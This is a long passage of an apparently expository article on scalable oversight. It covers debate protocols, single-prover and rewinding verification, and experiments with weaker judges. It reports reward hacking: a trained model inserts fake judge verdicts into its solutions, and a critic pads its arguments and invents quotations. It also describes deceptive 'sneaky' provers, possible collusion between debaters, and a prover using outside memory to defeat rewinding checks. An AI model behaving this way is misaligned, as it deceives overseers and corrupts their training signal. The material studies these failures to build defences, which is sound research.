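Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correct answers to all the subclaims would give the correct conclusion, so reversing her answers in B reverses her conclusion. B is therefore a nonempty sensitive block, and the weights tᵢ inside it sum to at least 1. All the weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know what is in B.

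If he does, Alice enters the next round with another false answer, and the same argument applies. After d rounds,

Pr[Alice loses] ≥ 1/ρ^d.

Over N independent runs, a lying Alice wins every time with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^N, which is less than e^(−N/ρ^d). To keep this below β, it is enough to choose N = ρ^d·ln(1/β). An honest Alice with suitable arguments wins every run, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss. With 99 subclaims per split, ρ = 4 and β = 1%, the numbers are:

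| Rounds d | Final subclaims q^d | ρ^d | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 19 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 295 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1,024 | 4,716 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10¹⁹ | about 1 million | about 4.8 million |

The number of runs grows roughly as the number of final subclaims to the power 0.3, which saves much work, but deep debates still need many runs. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that stability and compactness trade off, and that the important thing is how quickly the debate produces evidence of who is dishonest. The formula shows this trade-off, since ten rounds with ρ = 2 need as many runs as five with ρ = 4.

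In each five-round run, Alice answers 495 subclaims and one person makes one judgment. If Bob can predict what people would say, he can avoid most of these judgments by checking the final answers himself and calling on a person only when he finds a false one. Doubly-efficient debate would also need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion final subclaims.

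The guarantee assumes that human judgment is never wrong. If people misjudge one final subclaim in a thousand at random, an honest Alice has less than a 1% chance of winning all 4,716 runs. Allowing her a few losses doesn't help, because a lying Alice may also lose only about one run in a thousand. Asking several people about each disputed subclaim would reduce these random errors.

### Compared with prover-estimator debate

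The two protocols handle the same class of stable arguments, but the new guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question, not only on average. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) thought an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues' protocol shows that it isn't, at least for arguments of this kind.

Bob also no longer has to adapt to Alice and can follow the same random procedure against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. This is exactly true for Alice, who wins every run if she is honest, but only approximately true for Bob. His random procedure has a small chance of missing a lie, and he could do better by going straight to the flaw if he knew where it was.

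The new protocol also needs much less computation. For ten subclaims per split, ρ = 2 and three rounds, 37 runs catch a false claim with 99% probability, whereas the bound on Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate was about 2.5·10¹⁵ gates per bit of the question. Each further round multiplies the number of runs by ρ, whereas in prover-estimator debate it multiplied the size of Bob's circuit by about ρ². The new protocol therefore improves on exhaustive search whenever ρ is smaller than q.

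Training could still be slow. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a lying Alice may win 1,023 out of 1,024 runs, almost as many as an honest one. If a developer rewards her based on single runs, it may take many runs before she loses one and training starts to discourage lying.

### Why no other protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that the factor ρ^d is unavoidable if human judgment is a black box. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims. The checker can exchange any messages with her and use unlimited computing power, but it can query human judgment at most m times, counting both Bob's queries and the judge's.

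In one possible world, people's answers to the final subclaims make Alice's claim true. In another, people give the opposite answers on some set H of final subclaims, which makes her claim false. Alice sends the same messages in both worlds, so the checker can tell the worlds apart only by asking about a subclaim in H.

We can construct H by hiding errors as well as possible at every level. At the top split, draw a sensitive block using the packing weights as probabilities. For each subclaim in the block, draw a sensitive block from its own split, and continue down to the final subclaims. Reversing people's answers to the final subclaims chosen in this way reverses the answers to the chosen subclaims at every level, and so reverses the conclusion at the top. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, each draw includes a given subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ. A given final subclaim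 therefore ends up in H with probability at most 1/ρ^d, and m questions include one from H with probability at most m/ρ^d. For at least one choice of H, then,

|Pr[the checker accepts in the true world] − Pr[it accepts in the false world]| ≤ m/ρ^d.

To be right 99% of the time in both worlds, the checker needs a gap of at least 98%. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, it must ask at least 1,004 questions, while the protocol reaches the same reliability with 4,716. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the lower bound applies to each tree individually, not just to one chosen to be difficult.

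The theorem concerns a different obstacle from a hardcore set, where the judge lacks the computing power to work out the answer. In Li and colleagues' model, even a checker with unlimited computing power fails, because the information it needs is in human judgments it has not asked for. When an argument has a few flaws among a vast number of steps, like the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, no rule for the conversation can replace asking for those judgments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues had asked whether stability was necessary, and the theorem shows that it is necessary in this model.

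The lower bound applies to the combined work of Bob and the judge, including the search for a flaw, so it does not mean that a person must answer ρ^d questions. The judge in *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, reads only a few dozen bits because debaters with unlimited computing power find the flaw.

### Ways around the lower bound

The theorem assumes that the final subclaims are all different questions. If Alice splits a claim into 99 subclaims that all come down to the same question, one answer settles them all, although the AND rule still has ρ = 99. Real arguments often have some such overlap. For example, forty papers may depend on the same dataset, and a checker who notices this can examine the dataset once. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't make use of this overlap.

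The black-box assumption matters even more. In the factoring debate, every split has ρ = 10, and each final subclaim is that a particular number does not divide N. If the answers came from a black box, a checker would need about as many questions as there are possible divisors. But arithmetic connects the answers, so the Miller–Rabin test can show that N is composite with a few quick calculations, without finding a factor. Classical interactive proofs exploit such connections, but Li and colleagues doubt that the same methods could work for human judgment, because they would require something like reading the code that produces it. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would help.

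They also suggest exploiting Alice's limits. The proof allows the errors to be anywhere, regardless of how Alice came up with an argument that contains them. A real Alice has to construct her false argument with limited computing power, and Bob can solve the same kinds of problem as she can. For example, he could cross-examine a copy of her about a product of two primes he chose himself. Nobody has turned this idea into a protocol that works for unstable arguments in general.

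### Proofs in which every step matters

A mathematical proof is about as sensitive as an argument can be, because one false step may invalidate it. Suppose Alice splits a proof of 10,000 steps into ten parts, then splits each part into ten, and so on. Each split is an AND of ten subclaims, so ρ = 10, and after four rounds ρ^d is 10,000, the number of steps. If she splits in half each time, ρ falls to 2 but she needs 14 rounds, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Random sampling saves no work however Alice groups the steps.

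Mathematical subclaims can be checked without relying on human judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs of all of them in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not, however well the error is hidden. The debate then only has to deal with the other subclaims.

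This can also make the remaining argument more stable. In the four-subclaim example, suppose subclaim 1 is a theorem and the other three are pieces of empirical evidence. Once Lean has confirmed the theorem, the conclusion depends only on two of the three pieces of evidence, and ρ falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If the same thing happened in each of five rounds, ρ^d would fall from about 98 to about 8.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues more broadly for this division of labour, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. It cites Amazon Web Services, which already uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing access rules. AI systems can now write many formal proofs themselves. Lean's public benchmark, lean-eval, automatically checks proofs submitted for hard problems, most of which already have a known informal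 solution. By September 2026, the top system on its leaderboard, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 of the problems. That is good evidence that AI systems can formalise difficult known mathematics, but weaker evidence that they can prove whatever new claim a debate depends on.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Suppose Alice must prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A short statement is easy to check, but a long specification is an AND of many requirements, and omitting one can make it wrong, just as a false step invalidates a proof.

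Some arguments outside mathematics are as sensitive to a single error as a proof is. One bad clause may ruin a contract, and one bad step may ruin a plan, but nobody can prove in Lean that a clause is fair. Alice may sometimes find a more stable argument to use instead. For a large code change, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest that she provide many tests, so that the evidence is strong overall even if Bob doubts each test. But code with a backdoor that opens only for one secret input would probably pass them all, so the tests can support the claim that the code usually works but not that it has no backdoor.

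## One prover, no opponent, and human judgment as a black box

In sensitivity-based debate, Bob needs no knowledge of the subject, so a judge with enough computing power could do his job and perhaps wouldn't need an opponent at all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi want to do without one because debate works only if both models have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them argues for the truth. A developer may not be able to count on any of these conditions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any model.

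### Proofs that work with any oracle

Sumcheck needs only one prover, but it works only for computations that the verifier can read. The theorem that debate decides PSPACE relativizes, meaning it holds whatever black box the parties can query. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because sumcheck's last check needs the value of a polynomial at a random point, and a black box answers only queries made of 0s and 1s.

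Suppose the box returns an answer O(a, b) to each two-bit question. The simplest polynomial that agrees with all four answers has the following value at the point (10, 5):

36·O(0,0) − 45·O(0,1) − 40·O(1,0) + 50·O(1,1).

Every answer affects this value, so the verifier has to ask all four questions to compute it. If the questions are 100 bits long, about a dozen letters, it has to ask 2¹⁰⁰ of them. It could ask the prover for the value instead, but the reply would be a claim about another enormous sum, and a sumcheck of that sum would leave the verifier needing another value of the same kind. No protocol can fix this in general, because with a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses, IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE with probability 1.

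In 2025, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Its reason was that people can answer questions, but nobody can read their judgment as a circuit or ask them to assess a contract at the point (10, 5). Guan and colleagues give a different reason, which is that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have.

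The UK AISI team offered its claim as a rule of thumb and allowed for exceptions where the verifier can rely on something firmer than human judgment. One such case is the "self-proving" model, which Chen, Kalai and Xi describe as trained to give interactive proofs of its own answers. It works on computations that already have such proofs, so it doesn't need a relativizing theorem.

### One unfair clause in a thousand

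*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no single-prover protocol can save the verifier work on every computation that queries a random oracle. This holds even for arguments, which are protocols that only have to withstand cheating provers with limited computing power. The difficulty comes from computations whose output depends on every answer the oracle gives.

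Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people would judge all 1,000 of its clauses to be fair, and the verifier asks people about q of them. When every clause is fair, an honest prover must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose one clause, chosen at random, is unfair, and a dishonest prover behaves exactly as the honest prover would if every clause were fair. The verifier can notice only if it asks about the unfair clause, which happens with probability at most q/1,000. It therefore accepts the bad contract with probability at least 2/3 − q/1,000. Soundness requires the verifier to accept a bad contract with probability at most 1/3, so it must ask about at least 334 clauses.

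This is the reasoning behind Li and colleagues' lower bound, applied to an AND of 1,000 subclaims. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help the verifier, because a dishonest prover does no more work than an honest one. Debate avoids the problem because an honest opponent points out the unfair clause. Without an opponent, the verifier has to look for the error by sampling, which works only if a false conclusion requires many errors.

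### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that a few wrong answers cannot change the result. A computation that makes ℓ queries to the oracle is ε-robust if changing any εℓ or fewer of the answers leaves its output the same. For example, a majority of 66 out of 99 studies remains a majority if up to 16 of the answers, or about 16%, are wrong.

The definition is stricter when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a prover falsely says that an important study is irrelevant, then answers every later question truthfully. This counts as a single error, and the result must hold despite it, even though the error may have changed hundreds of later questions.

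One of their protocols uses cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question with its answer. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until it has one short string, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches this string and leads the computation to the claimed output. It does so with a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which lets a prover demonstrate knowledge of a very long solution in a short conversation.
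3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, along with the hashes that connect them to the short string.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

Once the answers are on a list, the rest of the computation contains no black box, so classical methods can check it. The hashes keep the prover from changing its list after it learns which entries the verifier will check. With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions. If the claim is false, more than 1% of the listed answers are false, so the chance that all 200 checks miss them is below e⁻², or about 13.5%. Repetition can make this chance arbitrarily small.

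Chen, Kalai and Xi also constructed protocols that withstand provers with unlimited computing power. In the version where questions can depend on earlier answers, the prover begins by sending checksums of its answers. The checksums are long enough that no two lists close to the correct one share them, so the prover has to settle on one list before the questioning starts. This protection adds to the verifier's running time, which, with a million questions and ε = 1%, includes a term of 10,000 times the circuit's depth. A computation that tolerates a 1% error rate also tolerates 0.1%, and setting ε to 0.1% cuts this term to a tenth but requires asking people about ten times as many questions.

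We don't yet know how often real tasks are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered human mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract check robust. If five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, a prover can make an unfair clause look fair by misreporting three of 5,000 answers. That is 0.06% of the answers, down from 0.1% with one judge per clause. Redundancy makes a task robust only if many separate judgments support the overall conclusion, as in a vote over studies.

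No rule that can return both "yes" and "no" is robust for every set of answers. If you change answers one at a time, from a set that leads to "yes" to a set that leads to "no", at some point a single answer decides the result. A majority rule reaches this point at 50 votes to 49. Robustness therefore depends on the true answers, which the verifier hasn't seen. In a vote, the verifier can guard against false answers by requiring proof of a wide margin, since a prover on the losing side would then have to give many of them.

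The honest prover also needs accurate answers. If it predicts human judgments instead of asking people, and is right 99% of the time, it passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but only if ε is well above the prover's error rate.

### An oracle with algebraic structure

The fourth protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* needs only one query and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions, so that G(i) is question i, and to a polynomial F that encodes the answers. If the prover is honest, F(z) equals O(G(z)) at every point z. The verifier picks a random point u, asks for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that O(G(u)) = F(u). Even one false answer makes F differ from the correct polynomial at almost every point, so the check will almost certainly catch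 it.

A database can serve as such an oracle, because its entries extend to a polynomial just as the four answers O(a, b) do. Whoever holds the whole database then has to compute the polynomial's value at G(u), which is usually not a real question. A person can't compute this value, so the protocol avoids the obstacle to sumcheck only for oracles that can answer at such points. Chen, Kalai and Xi regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

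### Returning the prover to an earlier state

Guan and colleagues replaced the hashes with a developer's ability to save a model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. A developer can't do this to an outside party. OpenAI's debate experiments used the same idea when a debater questioned an earlier copy of the opponent.

In a rewindable interactive proof, the prover computes the long list of answers and a record of the rest of the computation, both in encoded form, and keeps them instead of sending them. To read each entry, the verifier returns the prover to the moment just after it finished the list and asks for that entry. The reply can't depend on the verifier's other requests, so the prover can do no better than if it had written the list down in advance. Rewinding therefore makes the prover behave like the fixed predictor that the medical board examines in *Outcome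 Indistinguishability*.

Guan and colleagues consider a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits that is ε-robust on the given input. The verifier reads the circuit once and can reuse this preparation for any number of inputs. An honest prover then always convinces it of a correct output, while a cheating prover, even with unlimited computing power, convinces it of an incorrect one at most a third of the time. The honest prover's running time is nearly linear in the size of the computation. The table compares this protocol with the earlier ones, leaving out logarithmic factors and the overhead from greater reliability and longer questions. D is the circuit's depth, and d is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers.

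| Protocol | Sound against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Robust, with checksums | any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with hashes | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 | n |
| Robust, with rewinding | any prover the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preparation |

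The guarantee fails if the prover has memory outside the state that the verifier restores. A model that can write to a file or message another machine could record earlier questions and tailor its answers to them, passing each check separately without ever having one consistent list. The developer therefore has to control everything the model can write to, for example by running it in a virtual machine and restoring the whole machine each time.

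Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit, like the judge in the original MNIST debate. In each query, the classifier sees six randomly chosen inked pixels and outputs whether it predicts a particular digit. The circuit outputs the majority vote. They ran this on 50 images with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ votes, allowing a cheating prover a success probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries at every size, whereas computing the largest vote directly takes 67 million queries. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million votes and took an eighth as long at the largest size. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

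The number of queries stays constant because it depends on the margin of the vote, not on the number of votes. A margin of four to one would account for the number of queries, since a prover would then have to falsify 30% of the answers, and 78 random checks would miss them with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. But with such a lopsided vote, the verifier wouldn't need the prover, because the majority of about 125 random votes would be wrong just as rarely. The test therefore measures how many queries the protocol needs on a task that simple sampling can also solve. A prover is more useful when the answers feed into a long calculation whose result the verifier can't estimate by sampling.

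Flock, an existing proof system, uses cryptography to prove that someone has correctly computed many values of a hash function called BLAKE3. In a second test, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography with rewinding, and the prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Another reason they have to avoid cryptography is that AI systems have produced results, still under review, that would weaken some widely used assumptions, including one behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

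### Signed answers

Digital signatures can solve the contract problem without an opponent or a robust computation. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle sign each answer together with its question. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The prover collects signed answers, then proves that the computation gives the claimed output and that every answer has a valid signature. It can't claim that an unfair clause is fair, because it has no signature for that answer. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, this works for every computation that queries an oracle, with an efficient prover and a verifier that does far less work than the computation requires.

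The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the secret key safe. If the oracle is a doctor, she signs each judgment. A laboratory can sign its test results, and trusted hardware can sign the answers of a database or a model.

The method saves time for the verifier but not for the signer, who has to judge and sign all 1,000 clauses. Debaters can predict most human judgments, but predictions are unsigned, so they can't replace the signer's judgments here. Signatures are more useful when the answers come from a machine, or when many verifiers rely on the same human judgments.

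Chiesa and colleagues developed the method mainly to protect confidential data. They wanted a proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true, and they showed that without signatures this is impossible for some computations. For example, a company might claim to have a secret molecule that passes every test in a series. A cheat could pick a molecule at random and invent its results, and the verifier could expose the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires learning its structure. The impossibility also holds for debate. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and giving it only to the honest debater doesn't solve the problem either.

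*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) extends signed oracles to proofs that grow step by step with a long computation, and its verifier doesn't query the oracle. For oracles without signatures, it uses hidden spot checks, which catch a false claim with high probability if every possible run that supports the claim contains a substantial fraction of wrong oracle answers. This condition applies only to false claims, so a true claim may still depend on a single answer.

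### An honest opponent or a tolerant computation

Robustness and stability both require a false conclusion to rest on many errors, but stability is the weaker requirement. If a rule combining q subclaims is ε-robust for the answers at hand, every sensitive block contains more than εq subclaims. A uniformly random subclaim therefore falls in any given sensitive block with probability above ε, so the fractional block sensitivity ρ is below 1/ε. However, a ρ below 1/ε doesn't imply ε-robustness. If a conclusion requires subclaim 1 and at least two of three others, and all four are true, ρ is 2.5. Yet one error out of four can overturn the conclusion, so ε must be below 1/4. Sensitivity-based debate benefits from checking subclaim 1 more often than the others, an advantage that robustness misses because it counts all answers equally.

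The difference grows with depth. With five levels of majority votes, each over 99 subclaims and decided by 66 to 33, a prover has to falsify 17⁵ of the 99⁵ final answers, or about 0.015%, to reverse the conclusion. Uniform sampling needs about 31,000 questions to find such an error with 99% probability, whereas sensitivity-based debate needs about 4,100 runs with one question each. The single-prover protocols have a different advantage. They also check long calculations between the questions without requiring the verifier to follow them.

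These papers describe debate as assuming that one model is truthful. The theorems do need that assumption, but supporters of debate don't expect a model to be truthful by nature. They hope that competition will train models to argue honestly because honesty wins. According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, this hope still depends on good human input, a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. If two debaters settle into not exposing each other's lies, the judge has no protection.

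A single-prover protocol is sound even if the prover is entirely dishonest. But it can't make the prover cooperate, so a true claim may remain unproven, and its protection depends on facts about the question that the verifier may be unable to check. The contract with one unfair clause shows how different the assumptions are:

| Approach | What the verifier relies on | Human judgments for 1,000 clauses |
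|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | an honest opponent who can check the whole contract | 1 |
| One prover, with or without rewinding | many errors behind any false conclusion, which is not the case here | at least 334 |
| One prover with signed answers | an honest signer and a secure key | 1,000 |

The single-prover protocols also need a description of the computation in advance. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do, as is often the case when they train a model to exceed their own abilities. Doubly-efficient debate partly avoids this problem by letting Alice supply her own argument and using the computation only to check it. A single prover could do the same, but it could then choose an argument with very few errors. For example, if an argument splits the possible factors of N into ten intervals, then splits each interval into ten twice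 more, only one of the 1,000 final subclaims is false, and a verifier that checks 200 of them misses it four times out of five.

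## Experiments with trained provers and weaker judges

The proofs for the protocols described so far concern what an honest prover could do, but training may produce provers that are neither honest nor skilful. Since 2021, researchers have trained or prompted models to act as provers, critics and debaters, and have measured how well weaker models or people judge them. Few of these experiments meet two conditions. To resemble a hardcore set, an experiment needs a judge who sees the whole question and can still do little better than guess, and it also needs a dishonest side that is trying hard to win if it is to test soundness.

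### Provers that learn to convince a verifier

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021 as a way for neural networks to learn their own proof systems. The verifier network earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A more powerful prover network sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier gives one particular answer, right or wrong. The verifier therefore does best by relying on messages that no prover could send in support of a false answer.

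In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe this as research into when the equilibria of such games correspond to valid proof systems. In one equilibrium that does not, the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends nothing useful. Neither gains by changing its behavior alone, because useful messages would be ignored and the messages being sent are not worth reading. The verifier can avoid this by first committing to a rule, such as accepting only two primes whose product is N. A prover that has the right answer then does best to send it.

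Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this game in 2024 with language models and grade-school maths problems. A small verifier model learned to predict whether a written solution was correct. A larger model learned to play two roles, a helpful prover and a sneaky prover. It earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct when it played the helpful prover and wrong when it played the sneaky one. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to get the right answer.

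The sneaky prover makes this one of the few experiments in which the dishonest side trained to win. But school maths problems are far from a hardcore set, because most adults can solve them given time, and a solution of a few lines has few places to hide an error. The verifier also learned from problems with known answers, and developers won't have those answers where they need oversight most.

Noga Amit and colleagues (2024) kept the verifier fixed and trained only the prover. Their self-proving models must prove each answer to an ordinary, hand-written algorithm. One task is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, a model might answer 6 and send −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6.

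Zhang and colleagues note that soundness here must hold against every prover, while the model's ability to prove its answers is only measured over typical inputs. A badly trained model may therefore fail to prove true answers, but it can't prove false ones. The experiment shows that a network can learn to write proofs, but the verifier could have found the divisor itself with Euclid's algorithm, so the proofs don't extend what it can decide.

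In the neural interactive proofs of Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day (2025), both the verifier and the provers are neural networks, and the verifier may query one prover or several. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on graph isomorphism and on checking computer code. A trained verifier can handle questions for which nobody knows how to write a verification algorithm, but its soundness depends on its training and is not guaranteed. A prover may find a trick that the training did not cover.

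### Judges who haven't read the text

Most early experiments with language-model debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The debaters read the whole passage, but the judge sees only the parts they quote.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute many of the consultancy errors to the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted. Debates between copies of GPT-4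 did not show the same benefit.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with model debaters. Without help, model judges picked the right one of two answers 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, this rose to 76% and 88%. Verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but in consultancy more persuasive models made them less accurate. In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which weakens the comparison because consultancy had little chance of doing well.

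In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a calibrated judge and trained debaters on debates against copies of themselves. Debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

The judges' 48% accuracy on questions with two options is no better than guessing, as on a hardcore set, but these judges guessed because they hadn't read the passage. Most of them could have answered the questions if they had, and a single well-chosen quotation may be all they need. The 2018 MNIST experiment had the same limitation, since its judge lacked information rather than ability.

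In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with judges less capable than the debaters, using questions from mathematics, coding, logic and other fields. The results were much weaker. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly when the debaters have no extra information. The paper also warns that a weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts a very noisy training signal.

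### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who sees everything. They used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. A stronger model, the proposer, gives an answer and argues for it. A copy of the proposer acts as critic and says whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, which has no critic. The consultant defends its own answer rather than one the experimenters assign.

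The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. This penalises a judge that approves everything. If three quarters of the answers are correct, such a judge has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 43%.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, consultancy → debate |
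|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrinks to 7.3 points, because the judge does better in consultancy.

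Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained from debate, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of repeating it. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The study covered only five pairs, so this is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule.

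*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the team's own summary of the work, says instead that debate helps once the judge is above a threshold of capability. The threshold can't be the share of problems the judge solves alone, because Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its problems and gained from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of its own and didn't. But the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a threshold in general ability might still fit the results.

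The puzzles come closest to the theory. A judge that rarely finds the rule itself may still be able to check a proposed rule against the examples, much as a judge who can't factor N can multiply two primes. But the judge only had to decide whether a visible answer was right, and it checked most of its correct verdicts even without a critic, so its low solving rate doesn't make these puzzles hardcore for it.

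When debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements, so later rounds made little difference. In the theoretical protocols, later rounds narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. With a short program or a single grid, the critic can point to the error immediately, so little narrowing is needed.

Nobody rewarded these models for deceiving the judge, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score. This is encouraging if the critic is honest, but it is little evidence of what the judge would do with a critic trained to mislead it.

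### Rewarding a model for winning debates

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a debate to win. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as rewards for another model. Its main problem is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

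Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training and could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution. The judge voted on it eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the vote and received the remaining share as his reward. Neither reward depended on the correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

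Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge, such as a verdict in her own favour. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth closely for much longer, and Alice kept her accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
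|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The gain of 2.1 points is 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the gain. A developer without answer keys can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy later falls is hard to use even if its peak is high.

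Bob learned to cheat as well. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. In one version, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he got no reward for agreeing, so he learned during training to quibble over ambiguous wording instead.

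The test most relevant to a judge facing problems too hard for it used a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply in a third turn, she became nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and two turns, even though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference.

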